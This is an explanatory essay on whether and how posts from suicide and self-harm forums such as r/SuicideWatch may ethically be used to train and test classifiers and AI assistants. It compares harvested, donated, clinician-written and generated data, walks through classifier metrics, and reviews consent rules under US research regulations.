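# Using suicide and self-harm posts to train AI safety models: ethics and usefulness

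## Crisis posts and the models built from them

People who are thinking about suicide or hurting themselves often write about it in online communities, where others in the same position answer them. A crisis post is an online message in which someone discloses suicidal thoughts, self-harm or acute distress. Since the 2010s, researchers have copied crisis posts in bulk to build classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories, such as levels or signs of suicide risk. AI companies could also use text by people in crisis to train or test how general-purpose conversational assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond when a user discloses a wish to die.

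Crisis posts are attractive as training data because people wrote them unprompted, in their own words, during the crisis. This is also the main reason people are uneasy about using them.

### One post, four uses

Take this post on a peer-support forum, which is invented:

> Throwaway because my brother knows my main account. Been awake since 3 thinking everyone would be fine without me. I'm not going to do anything tonight. I just wanted to tell someone who won't panic.

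The post could end up in general pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody labels the post at this stage, and probably nobody at the company reads it. Its few dozen words change the model's internal numbers very slightly, which makes the model a little better at predicting similar text, such as how tired people phrase things at night, which words tend to surround "fine without me", and, if the dataset includes the comments, what strangers write back. One post has almost no effect, but a model trained without any posts like it would presumably be worse at interpreting a user who writes this way.

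Training a classifier requires posts and labels, and the labels determine much of what it learns. *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Yeskuatov, Chua and Foo, 2022) reviewed 26 studies that built such models from Reddit, a large site of topic-based forums called subreddits. Seven of the studies produced a yes-or-no answer and 19 graded the level of risk. In 18 of them, the researchers merged everything a user had posted into one document and judged the user rather than each post. Some labels come from people who read the text, as in a University of Maryland dataset that clinicians graded, and others come from where the text appeared.

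*Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) extends the second method well beyond crisis posts. Its positive examples are everything that 500 people wrote before their first post on r/SuicideWatch, Reddit's main forum for suicidal thoughts. On average, these users had made about ten earlier posts, the last within a day and a half of the disclosure. The aim is to catch people before they say anything explicit. But an earlier comment about a football match also counts as a positive example if its author later posted on r/SuicideWatch. The label records what the person did next, and the text may or may not contain any sign of it.

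A developer who wants to shape an assistant's replies needs a different pairing, of posts with good answers. Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a chosen set of texts, then makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. The answers can come from professionals or from the forum itself, in which case the developer is using the commenters' words as well as the poster's. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes using professionals. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal responses and some by rating the model's responses. The paper also lists data from real-world conversations among the company's tools for finding out where risks arise, but it does not mention forum posts.

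Developers can also shape replies with instructions alone. *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) compares replies to r/SuicideWatch posts written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with those written by people on the forum. The prompts given to GPT-4o described the risk factors in a post and the features of supportive replies. Its replies had better structure and stayed closer to the content of the post, but they were more formal, more complex and less varied, and the psychologists on the team found too little real empathy in them. The human comments serve as a standard of comparison because they show how peers talk to each other, which a clinician's model answer cannot show.

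The remaining use of crisis posts is testing, which does not change the model. The tester keeps the post out of training, runs it through the system, and checks the result against a human label (for a classifier) or a rubric, a written list of criteria (for an assistant's reply). The post makes the test realistically difficult. In the invented example, the poster hints at a wish to be dead, rules out acting "tonight" and asks for calm. A system that reacts only to blunt statements will miss the hint, and one that replies with a long list of hotline numbers will ignore the request for calm. Test items need not come from real people, however. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports results on conversations that the company designed to imitate high-risk situations.

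### Who writes these posts, and for whom

r/SuicideWatch dates from 2008 and is the main example because so much of the research draws on it. It had a little over 58,000 subscribers when researchers collected its posts up to 2016 for *Automatic extraction of informal topics from online suicidal ideation*. Yeskuatov and colleagues put it at 366,000 members in 2022, and Shimgekar and colleagues at more than 516,000 in February 2025. Reddit also hosts r/depression and r/selfharm, and people look for similar support on TalkLife, 7 Cups and ReachOut, which are separate services.

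The forum offers peer support under fairly strict rules. Its guidelines prohibit false promises, abuse and "tough love", according to *Analysing Meso and Macro conversation structures in an online suicide support forum* (2020), and moderators remove comments that break them. Most of the people who answer posts are not professionals. Slate (2015) profiled a moderator, Laura, who had volunteered on a suicide hotline for more than 15 years and at first thought someone had to shut the forum down. She later checked it two or three times a day, removing unhelpful comments and pointing people to mental health resources.

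The best figures on why people post come from a survey of social media in general. In *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, Robinson, La Sala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,549 Australians, of whom 267 had sought support on social media for self-harm or suicide, either for themselves or for someone else. About 45% of the 267 said social media was free and easy to access, 43% did not want to worry or burden friends and family, and 41% wanted to connect with people who had similar experiences. Posting did not reliably help. Of 145 respondents who had posted or created content about self-harm or suicide, 34% found it helpful and 22% found it harmful; about a quarter said it had stopped them feeling suicidal, and about a quarter said it had increased their suicidal thoughts. The figures are rough because these small groups were recalling their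 own experience.

Stigma is the other part of the explanation, and also the researchers' best argument for using the data. Yeskuatov and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 71 studies, which found that nearly 80% of people outside psychiatric care who later died by suicide had not revealed suicidal intentions when asked. If people write on a forum what they will not tell a doctor, their posts contain evidence missing from clinical records.

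Anonymity makes disclosure easier. Reddit requires only a username, and many people create a throwaway account with no personal information, which they use once or briefly. *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (2020) cites earlier findings that anonymity increases self-disclosure and that content from throwaway accounts is more negative and self-focused. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021) found that people used throwaways more often to seek support than to give it.

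It is harder to estimate how common throwaways are. *Posting patterns in peer online support forums and their associations with emotions* cites an earlier count in which 4.5% of 1,209 users of mental health subreddits had throwaway accounts, and 61% of those accounts had posted exactly once. The count included only usernames containing "throw", so it is probably too low. Single posts are also normal on r/SuicideWatch in general. *Temporal and diurnal variation in social media posts* analysed a dataset of 42,723 authors and 90,518 posts, in which the median author had posted once. This seriously limits classifiers that judge users by their history, because often there is none.

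People wrote these posts for others with similar experiences, on a forum whose moderators keep out the cruel and the merely curious, and often from accounts meant to keep family and acquaintances from recognising them. Most presumably know that anyone with a browser can read the posts, but knowing that is very different from expecting a research team or an AI company to store the text and build something from it.

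Some people post on r/SuicideWatch about a friend or relative, or to comfort others, so a dataset that treats every post as a disclosure of the poster's own suicidal thoughts will contain errors. Severity also varies widely among genuine disclosures. Shimgekar and colleagues sorted 59,607 posts by three risk factors from a psychological theory of suicide: feeling cut off from others, feeling like a burden, and having become able to face pain and death. Only 1,508 posts, about 2.5%, showed all three. The team sorted the posts computationally, using a codebook it had developed, and nobody assessed the people who wrote them.

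### What the clinical terms mean

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead and active when the person thinks about attempting suicide. Some definitions are stricter, and Yeskuatov and colleagues use "active" only for intending and planning an attempt. They also warn that passive ideation can turn active quickly, so passive statements still need attention.

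Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate self-harm without a wish to die. "Self-harm" alone is often broader. The definition Robinson and colleagues gave their respondents covers self-injury and self-poisoning, whether or not the person intended to die. Two datasets labeled "self-harm" may therefore contain quite different things.

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) is a clinical scale that grades both thoughts and behaviour. It has five levels of ideation:

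1. a wish to be dead
2. thoughts of killing oneself, with no method, intent or plan
3. thoughts that include a possible method, with no intent to act
4. some intent to act, with no specific plan
5. intent to act, with a specific plan

Behaviour has its own categories: preparation, attempts that the person or someone else stopped, and actual attempts. The scale records non-suicidal self-injury separately.

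The invented post fits this scheme badly. "Everyone would be fine without me" suggests level 1 without quite stating it. "Not going to do anything tonight" denies immediate intent but doesn't rule out acting later. A clinician would ask a follow-up question, but someone labelling the post has only the text and will have to guess or apply a rule.

### How to score a classifier

In a hypothetical example, a classifier is run on 1,000 posts, of which 100 are actually at-risk. It flags the posts it classifies as needing attention.

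| | Truly at-risk | Without risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of at-risk posts that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of posts without risk that it does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (80 of 170, or about 47%). More than half of the classifier's flags are wrong, despite its fairly high sensitivity and specificity, because posts without risk outnumber at-risk posts nine to one.

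The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, twice their product divided by their sum. It is 0.59 for the at-risk category and 0.94 for the category without risk, which has 98% precision and 90% recall. Macro F1 is the average of the categories' F1 scores, with each category weighted equally regardless of how many posts it contains, and comes to 0.76.

Macro F1 is useful because plain accuracy misleads. This classifier labels about 890 of the 1,000 posts correctly. A program that never flagged anything would label about 900 correctly, giving it slightly higher accuracy even though it missed everyone in danger. That program's macro F1 would be 0.47.

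### How many people tell an assistant

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Neither figure can be derived from the other because they use different units and thresholds. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* converted the share of users into a number of people. OpenAI's chief executive had announced 800 million weekly users that same month, and 0.15% of that is about 1.2 million people a week, more than twice the total membership of r/SuicideWatch.

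OpenAI warned that small changes in measurement can greatly affect estimates of something this rare, and that its own estimates might change materially. Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. A hypothetical classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag about 2,200 users, or 0.22%. At 99% specificity, still excellent by most standards, it would flag about 11,200, or 1.1%, and only about one in nine of them would truly be at risk. An estimate based only on the number of flags would therefore be five times as high after specificity fell by less than one percentage point.

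Later figures do not settle the matter. OpenAI's May 2026 update calls such cases rare but gives no new percentage. Surveys of young people measure something much broader. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, though the earlier survey used slightly different wording. The survey's research paper, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, estimates that this is roughly 8 million people, about 5 million of whom had told nobody about it. Most of them were presumably dealing with ordinary unhappiness. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study with 58 participants, describes the rate at which people intend to turn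 to chatbots about suicidal thoughts as still unknown.

Disclosures to assistants make up a tiny share of traffic but come from a very large number of people, and the systems that receive them have to be built from some data. This raises two separate questions, whether anyone may use the invented author's post to build or check those systems without the author's agreement, and whether the post would make them any better. The answers can differ, since a company might have every right to use a post that would not improve its model, while a classifier that finds people in danger might depend on text its authors would have refused to hand over.

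## Choosing the training text: community posts and the alternatives

A developer who would rather not use the invented author's post can get text from people who volunteer their posts for research, from clinicians, from the developer's own product, or from a language model that writes imitations. None of these can directly replace a forum. Clinicians, for instance, usually write examples of how they think someone should answer, whereas a crisis post shows how someone tells strangers about wanting to die.

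| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Whose agreement it has | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested community posts | Disclosures to peers, in people's own words | What happened to the author afterwards | Usually nobody's | Labelling; the authors' privacy |
| Donated text | Everyday posts by people whose history is known | People who would never volunteer | The donor's, or a relative's after a death | Recruitment; slow access |
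| Clinician-written examples | Good replies | How people write when no clinician is involved | The clinician's | Professional time |
| Product conversations | How users talk to an assistant over many messages | Disclosures that the company fails to detect | Varies with the company's terms and the user's choices | Users' trust; outsiders can't check the work |
| Model-generated text | Any topic or style the developer can describe | Whatever the generating model never learned | No author to ask, though real posts may have shaped it | Checking that it is realistic |

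### Harvested posts

The great advantage of forums is the quantity of text. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) used 231,998 Reddit posts, half from r/SuicideWatch and half from r/teenagers, a general forum for adolescents. Nobody had to recruit authors or read the posts, because the forum each post came from served as its label. This saves a lot of work, but it is crude. It mislabels r/SuicideWatch posts about friends and relatives, and it treats suicidal teenagers who post on r/teenagers as not at risk.

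Better labels cost much more. *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* (2026) describes a South Korean effort to collect examples of harmful content about suicide. The team found that medical experts were expensive to hire as annotators and warned that the material could distress them. Collecting the text was easier. The team gathered 12,125 tweets and 13,104 items from question-and-answer sites, and 359 of the tweets and 33 of the items went into the finished benchmark.

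Even a large collection can underrepresent some topics. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) notes that depression, anxiety, relationship problems and hopelessness come up constantly in suicide datasets, while racism and immigration rarely do. A classifier trained on such data may treat hopelessness as sufficient evidence of suicidal thoughts, whatever else the post contains, and may underreact to someone in despair about being deported. Adding more posts from the same forum probably won't help much, since they will have roughly the same mix of topics.

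The other big gap is outcome data. A researcher can see how desperate a post sounds, but usually doesn't know whether its author felt better by morning or attempted suicide that week. A model trained on those posts learns to recognise text that sounds like risk, which is useful but isn't the same as recognising when someone is in danger.

### Donated text

OurDataHelps is a website where people donate their social media posts and other digital records to mental health research. Some donors have survived a suicide attempt, some are giving the records of a relative who died, and some have never attempted suicide but want to help. Donors answer a questionnaire about past attempts and their dates, so researchers can look at what a person wrote in the weeks before an attempt.

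MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues (2021), in *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment*, asked competing research teams to predict from donated tweets who had attempted suicide. The organisers began with 3,631 donors, including 1,613 who had made an attempt. They needed people who had donated Twitter data, given a date for the attempt, and reported their age and gender so that each could be paired with a similar person who had made no attempt. That left 250 people with data from before an attempt. Only 97 of them had tweeted in the six months before the attempt, and only 68 in the last 30 days.

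The results are hard to interpret because they come from so few people. The test set for the 30-day task contained 22 people, 11 of whom had attempted suicide, so a single person could change a system's sensitivity by nine percentage points. The best system had an F1 score of 0.69, and no other team beat the 0.64 scored by the organisers' simple word-counting model. In the six-month task, which had 30 people in the test set, the best score was 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the word-counting model. MacAvaney and colleagues note that an earlier study using OurDataHelps records had 418 people with attempts, but it reached that number by also harvesting data from people who had mentioned an attempt publicly.

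Access was slow as well. The teams had to work inside a data enclave, a closed computing environment with no internet connection, and staff reviewed everything that went in or out. Of the 21 teams that signed up, five submitted results by the deadline. The organisers attributed most of the trouble to running a short competition on a system designed for slower work, and suggested admitting teams gradually. The enclave made donation easier, though, because the company behind OurDataHelps could sign one agreement with the enclave instead of negotiating with every team.

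Recruitment has remained difficult. In *Study Design and Lessons Learned From Using Google Takeout Donations*, Comtois, Smythe and colleagues (2026) sought 1,000 American adults with current suicidal thoughts who would donate their Google search histories. Their survey system logged 15,120 records, but they ended up with only 485 eligible participants. Almost 64% of the initial group dropped out or refused. From a group of 3,277, the team lost 446 people who had trouble downloading their data and another 252 who had made too few searches. The team also identified 489 fraudulent records, presumably in part because participants could earn up to $240 in gift cards.

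Collecting forum posts by donation would be easier than these figures suggest, because the study also asked people to complete surveys every two weeks for a year. Still, at the same yield, a developer would need more than 300,000 sign-ups to get 10,000 donors.

Donation gives people a real choice. Comtois and colleagues showed potential participants a video about the study and excluded anyone who could not pass a quiz on it after two attempts. Consent is less clear for posthumous donations, because a relative agreed instead of the author. Donation also doesn't guarantee useful text. *Development and evaluation of Dona, a privacy-preserving donation platform for messaging data* describes software that removes the message text in the donor's browser and passes on only anonymous IDs, times and message lengths. This protects donors very well but leaves no text from which a language model could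 learn how people write.

Donors are also an unusual group. Most of the people in the 2021 competition were women aged 18 to 24, and all of them were willing to give researchers access to an account, except those whose records came from a relative. The invented author, who opened a throwaway account so that a brother wouldn't find the post, seems an unlikely donor. Harvesting can include people like this only because it doesn't ask their permission.

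### Generated text

A language model can write thousands of imitation crisis posts in an afternoon, on whatever topics the developer chooses, but the developer can't easily tell whether the posts resemble what people in crisis write.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, built DeepSuiMind, a dataset of 1,308 generated texts meant to hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them. The team started with two ideas from psychology, one from a reaction-time test of how readily people associate themselves with death or with life, and the other a list of automatic negative thoughts, such as treating anything short of perfection as total failure.

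For each text, the team combined patterns of this kind with a condition or stressor, such as loneliness, unemployment or bullying, and a realistic scenario, such as a factory closure. It then prompted a language model to write the text. Two annotators read each result, and the team kept it only if both thought it contained suicidal ideation.

This procedure has two weaknesses. First, the team took themes and scenarios from real Reddit posts, which psychiatrists had labelled for an earlier dataset, so the generated texts still draw on the posts of people in crisis, who presumably were never told. Second, the filter removed any text whose hint at least one annotator missed, although such hints are what make implicit ideation hard to detect.

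Song and colleagues tested a classifier on a version of DeepSuiMind with 1,605 texts. The classifier was BERT, an older and fairly small language model, fine-tuned on real posts. It caught 96.7% of the suicidal posts in the Reddit test set and 88.5% of the generated texts, so its miss rate was more than three times as high on the generated texts.

Text length may also be part of the explanation, along with subtlety. The generated texts averaged 420 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 168 for the Reddit posts, and the team set BERT's maximum input to 256. If the software cut off the rest, BERT never processed a large part of a typical generated text.

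F1 fell less, from 97.4% to 93.9%, but the second figure means very little because every text in DeepSuiMind is a positive case. False alarms are impossible, so precision is automatically 100%, and a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

One system in the study came close to doing this. Song and colleagues prompted GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to look for any possible sign of risk, and it scored 99.5% on DeepSuiMind. On the Reddit test set, its F1 was 71.0%, despite sensitivity of almost 100%. With equal numbers of posts from the two forums, those figures imply that it flagged about 82% of the r/teenagers posts. A useful generated test set therefore also needs harmless texts, preferably gloomy ones that use the same words as the suicidal ones.

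Evidence on training with generated text is more encouraging. In an experiment Ghanadian and colleagues published in 2024, ChatGPT wrote posts covering a range of topics, and the team added 10%, 20% and then 30% of the University of Maryland's Reddit data. With 30%, the classifier matched or outperformed one trained on all of the real data. The experiment doesn't show that the developer could do without real posts, and because the team didn't add more than 30%, it also doesn't show whether more of them would have helped further.

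*SynSym* (2026) goes further on a related task, identifying psychiatric symptoms in social media posts. The system breaks each symptom into narrower ideas, has a language model express them in different styles, and combines symptoms that tend to occur together in patients. Models trained only on the resulting text performed about as well as models trained on real data, and improved when fine-tuned on real data. This approach may be easier for symptoms than for suicide risk. A developer can define insomnia and ask for 500 descriptions of it, but the risk in a crisis post can depend on what the writer avoids mentioning.

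In both cases, generated text replaced much of the real data, but some real data still helped. Needing fewer authors matters ethically because a developer can't realistically ask 100,000 people for permission to use their posts, but might be able to ask a few hundred.

Generated posts can also partly fill gaps in forum data. In their 2026 paper, Ghanadian and colleagues compared a model's average activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, for posts on a given topic with the average for unrelated posts. Immigration, family problems and financial crisis stood out more distinctly after training with generated text. This measurement doesn't show whether the model would then catch more suicidal people with those problems.

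Generated posts may also fill gaps in the real data with stereotypes. *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (2024) compares human-written text about the causes of depression with text that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, generated for different races and genders. It warns that training a later model on biased generated text can lead it to misrepresent minorities. Checking for this requires real posts by the people concerned, so a developer who generates posts about immigration because real ones are scarce will have little to check them against.

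### What the laboratories say they use

Most of this evidence is about classifiers. Companies that build assistants describe the later stages of training in some detail, and they mainly mention clinicians, feedback and text they have produced themselves.

OpenAI starts with what it calls taxonomies, detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and to how the model should and shouldn't behave in them. It uses them both to teach the model and to measure its behaviour. The clinicians who help, including those who write ideal responses, come from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries.

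Clinicians can supply replies that a professional is willing to endorse, which a forum usually can't. But they don't always agree on what a good reply is. When OpenAI's experts scored responses as desirable or undesirable, agreement ranged from 71% to 77%. A colleague would probably change something in any one clinician's ideal response, so a developer needs several clinicians and a way to settle their disagreements.

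Clinicians are a weaker source for the user's side of the conversation. A psychiatrist knows how patients talk to psychiatrists, but many people write online because they don't want to talk to one. In its account, OpenAI says clinicians wrote responses to prompts about mental health but doesn't explain where the prompts came from.

In May 2026 OpenAI described further training for ChatGPT to take account of earlier context. A request that looks ordinary by itself can be alarming after something the user wrote an hour earlier or in a different conversation. A model trained for safety reasoning now writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. The notes are kept for a limited time, and OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to use them when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Clinicians advised on when to create a summary and how long earlier context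 should count.

Crisis posts are poor material for teaching a model to recognize risk across several conversations. Many people post on r/SuicideWatch only once, and even a long exchange with other forum members differs greatly from a week of conversations with an assistant. Users' conversations with the assistant are the natural source. OpenAI uses real conversations to find out where risks arise, but its description of the May update doesn't specify what text it used for training.

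A company that wants to train on product conversations also has to find the relevant ones. Disclosures are so rare that this requires a detector, and the sample will leave out any conversations the detector misses. The company could keep improving at handling the disclosures it already recognises while learning nothing about the others.

Users may also object. Crisis lines hold some of the most relevant conversations, but Crisis Text Line faced a strong backlash for sharing supposedly anonymous data with a for-profit spin-off (*Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm*, 2024).

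Anthropic relies partly on a system prompt, which gives Claude standing instructions before a conversation begins, and partly on reinforcement learning, which rewards Claude for appropriate answers during training. Anthropic determines which answers are appropriate using human preference data (people's feedback on how Claude should act) and data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. In-house experts advise on the behaviour the company wants.

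According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company also works with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, and passes what it learns to the training team to help Claude engage with people who mention self-harm without misreading what they want. The same account describes Anthropic's classifiers as Claude models that the company has prompted or fine-tuned for the task, but it doesn't name the text used to build any suicide classifier.

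For testing, Anthropic writes artificial messages and also uses real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users shared anonymously through a feedback button. Pressing the button is more deliberate than accepting terms of service, but it involves much less than OurDataHelps asks of its donors. Someone who presses it to complain about a bad reply may not be thinking about future tests.

Neither company describes fine-tuning its assistant on posts from crisis forums. But their accounts don't list the pretraining sources, which may include r/SuicideWatch or similar communities. They also don't give the number of training examples or identify the people whose preferences the companies used.

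The important question is what the model learned from during pretraining. A clinician's reply can teach an assistant how to answer "everyone would be fine without me" only if the model already partly understands the sentence. It probably learned that from human writing on the web, some of which may well have come from people in crisis. If so, a company could depend on crisis posts without anyone there having decided to use them.

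To measure this, a company could train two versions of the same model, removing crisis communities from the pretraining text of one, and give both the same later training. Clinicians who didn't know which was which could then compare their replies to indirect disclosures. A full-scale test would be expensive, but a small model would be a reasonable start. Neither company's account reports a test like this, and the classifier studies can't replace it. When ChatGPT writes the training posts, they still reflect whatever it learned from real people in pretraining.

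### Example: learning teenagers' slang

Suppose a team wants an assistant to recognise slang that teenagers use to talk about distress without adults noticing. In this invented case, some teenagers have started writing that they have "gone beige" to mean they are thinking about dying. Other people use the same phrase about boring clothes.

A language model can't generate good examples that use slang newer than its training data. Clinicians will learn a new phrase when a patient explains it, possibly months after it appears. OurDataHelps could help with older expressions, but the tweets in the 2021 competition won't contain new slang.

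The product's conversations will contain the phrase, but a detector that hasn't been trained to recognize it won't find it, and staff would have to search through many unrelated messages. Teenagers should also be scarce on Claude.ai, because Anthropic requires its users to be at least 18. Collecting forum posts would probably work, but it would mean copying large numbers of posts by minors, almost all of them irrelevant, and then guessing what the phrase means from context.

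But the team needs a list of expressions and their meanings rather than posts, and young people can provide that list without disclosing anything about themselves. The least intrusive option is to pay a panel of teenagers and young adults, including some with experience of self-harm, with a clinician on hand and parents' permission where necessary. For each expression, the panel explains the worrying meaning, the harmless meaning and how to tell them apart. A language model then writes invented messages using the expressions in both senses, and the panel throws out any that nobody their age would write.

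This combines donation with generation, except that people donate their knowledge of the language instead of accounts of their own crises. It also fits the findings of *#BeSeen*, a British study of young people's views on sharing self-harm images and on research use of their social media. Most responses were positive about sharing posts for research, but most participants stressed that they should be able to consent. People who volunteer for such a study are probably more relaxed about research than those who don't, which is another reason to ask for consent.

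A panel's members may not know the slang of another city or a closed group, and their list will go out of date quickly. They also can't say how often "gone beige" is about clothes, and that frequency will largely determine how many false alarms the assistant produces.

So the team should test on some real text. It could ask panel members and other volunteers to donate a few dozen messages containing the expressions, including harmless ones, and keep these out of training. A few dozen is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but it should show whether the invented messages were very unrealistic. If the assistant does poorly on the donated messages, the team has a much better case for looking at public posts, and it can search for particular expressions instead of copying an entire forum.

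## Deciding whether posts may be used without consent

Suppose a university team has tried the alternatives and still wants real posts. It plans to copy 50,000 of them from r/SuicideWatch, including the invented author's, and train a classifier on them without asking the people who wrote them. The team submits the plan to the university's ethics board, a committee that reviews research on people (called an institutional review board, or IRB, in the United States). A US board will probably let the team go ahead, possibly without a full review.

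### What the US rules ask

The Common Rule is the main set of US regulations on research with people. It covers research that a federal agency conducts or supports, though many universities send all their studies to an ethics review board.

The board first asks whether the project is research. The US Department of Health and Human Services's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Building a classifier that the team means to publish qualifies. A company improving its own product could argue that it isn't trying to produce generalizable knowledge, and the rule wouldn't normally bind it without federal money anyway.

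The board then asks whether the project has human subjects. A human subject is a living person from whom a researcher obtains information through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Posts by people who have since died fall outside this definition, but the team will rarely know which posts those are. Copying a post involves no interaction with its author, so the answer depends on whether the post is private and identifiable.

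Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record them. It is also private if someone gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. The invented author posted publicly and wanted strangers to read the post, so it is hard to call it private by either definition. Information is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is. A throwaway username doesn't reveal that, but the text might. Federal agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, so a board's answer could change.

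If the board decides that the posts aren't private, the project has no human subjects and the rule doesn't apply. If it decides that they are private and identifiable, the team can still claim the exemption reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*. It lets researchers reuse such information without consent if the information is publicly available, or if they record it in a way that hides people's identities, don't contact anyone and don't try to re-identify anyone. Research on public forum posts nearly always falls outside the rule or qualifies for the exemption.

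Ethics boards disagree about whether research on public posts is exempt human subjects research or doesn't involve human subjects at all. *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* (Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze, 2017) explains that a team whose research involves human subjects has to ask its board for an exemption, while a team whose research doesn't needs no approval. The paper's anonymous reviewers disagreed about the rule. One thought online data might not qualify for an exemption if it included account names, and the other thought health research on public posts didn't involve human subjects.

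The exemption also predates this kind of research. An archived page from the US National Institutes of Health, *FAQs from Applicants*, explains "publicly available" with the example of census data, which is much less personal than a stranger's post about their own distress. *Considerations and Recommendations Concerning Internet Research and Human Subjects Research Regulations*, approved by the federal advisory committee SACHRP (2013), warned that rules written over thirty years earlier left many questions about internet research unanswered. A year later OHRP (2014), the federal office that oversees the rules, still had no formal written guidance on the subject.

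Asking permission can make approval harder. Benton and colleagues warn that research involving contact with users may lose its exemption and typically needs a full review. A team that copies 50,000 posts without contacting anyone may therefore face less scrutiny than one that asks 50 users for permission.

When no exemption applies, a board can still waive consent if, among other conditions, the research poses no more than minimal risk and the team couldn't practicably do it without the waiver. HHS defines minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine medical or psychological examinations. Keeping someone's posts in a locked file with thousands of others probably meets that standard, but a leak that led a family member to discover the person's throwaway account would not, so the waiver depends on how well the team can keep the data secure.

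### What fuller guidance adds

A project can be exempt from full review without anyone having judged it to be right. Benton and colleagues would have the team ask what good the research could do, what harm it could cause, and whether the same good could feasibly be done with less harm. The exemption doesn't require the team to answer the last question, which may be the hardest one for crisis posts because the team has to explain why donated or generated text wouldn't be adequate.

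They recommend obtaining consent where possible but accept that nobody can get it from millions of people. As a partial substitute, they suggest that the team state on its website what data it collects, how it protects them and what it will do with them, and let people opt out by giving their account name. The University of Rochester's guidelines already require something similar. This is weak protection for people who post on r/SuicideWatch, because the invented author would have to learn that the study exists, find the website and hand over the name of an account created to stay anonymous. A notice on the forum, posted with the moderators' agreement, would reach more people.

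Benton and colleagues' advice on labels is more useful. They treat labels as sensitive even when the posts are public, because "high risk" next to a username is new information that the user never posted and might strongly dispute. They suggest storing labels and posts separately, linking them only by an anonymous ID, and making any other team that receives the data accept the same protections.

The Association of Internet Researchers, an academic society, treats ethics as a series of questions to revisit throughout a project. Its 2012 guidelines say that a researcher's duty to protect people grows with their vulnerability, so people who post in crisis are owed more care, even on an open forum. The third version, approved by its members in 2019, suggests that researchers who can't ask everyone for consent could at least ask the few people they want to quote. This helps when a study quotes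 posts, but not when it only uses them to train a classifier.

The British Psychological Society's guidelines on internet research allow researchers to proceed without consent where people probably don't expect privacy, or where the value of the research justifies observing them without telling them. A team that wants to use the posts can argue that people don't expect privacy on an open forum, but a critic can answer that posting from a throwaway account suggests they do.

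*Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* (Ford, Shepherd and colleagues, 2021) reviews 47 articles and reports. The commentators generally accepted using public posts without consent, as long as users stayed anonymous. Ford and colleagues add that researchers should look for possible harms, put public benefit before private gain, be open about their purpose and methods, and consult the users concerned.

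*Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) describes a 2024 paper in which Herington, Li and Pisani argue that removing identifiers may not be enough to justify skipping consent for digital mental health data. They also want people to be able to withdraw their data and have a say in study design, and they want the benefits and burdens shared fairly. On this view, a team would need to meet these conditions even if it had perfectly anonymised its posts.

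Common practice is a poor guide to which standard is right. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), a study of people who said on Reddit that they had bipolar disorder, had approval from a Lancaster University ethics committee and didn't ask users for consent. It gave three reasons: Reddit's privacy policy allows copying, asking hundreds or thousands of people is often infeasible, and earlier guidelines and similar projects had accepted a waiver. Later teams can now cite this study as a precedent too. Shilton (2021), in *Emerging Ethics Norms in Social Media Research*, thinks ethics boards can learn from the norms researchers are converging on, but warns that agreement among researchers doesn't make a practice right. *Contextual Consent* (2017) cites an estimate that only around 5% of papers using social media data describe their consent procedures, so there is also little open discussion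 of the practice.

### Testing the argument for use

The usual argument for using posts without consent is that the posts are public, that contacting the people who wrote them could cause distress, that the research could save lives, and that the team will disguise everyone's identity. Each of these claims is at least partly true.

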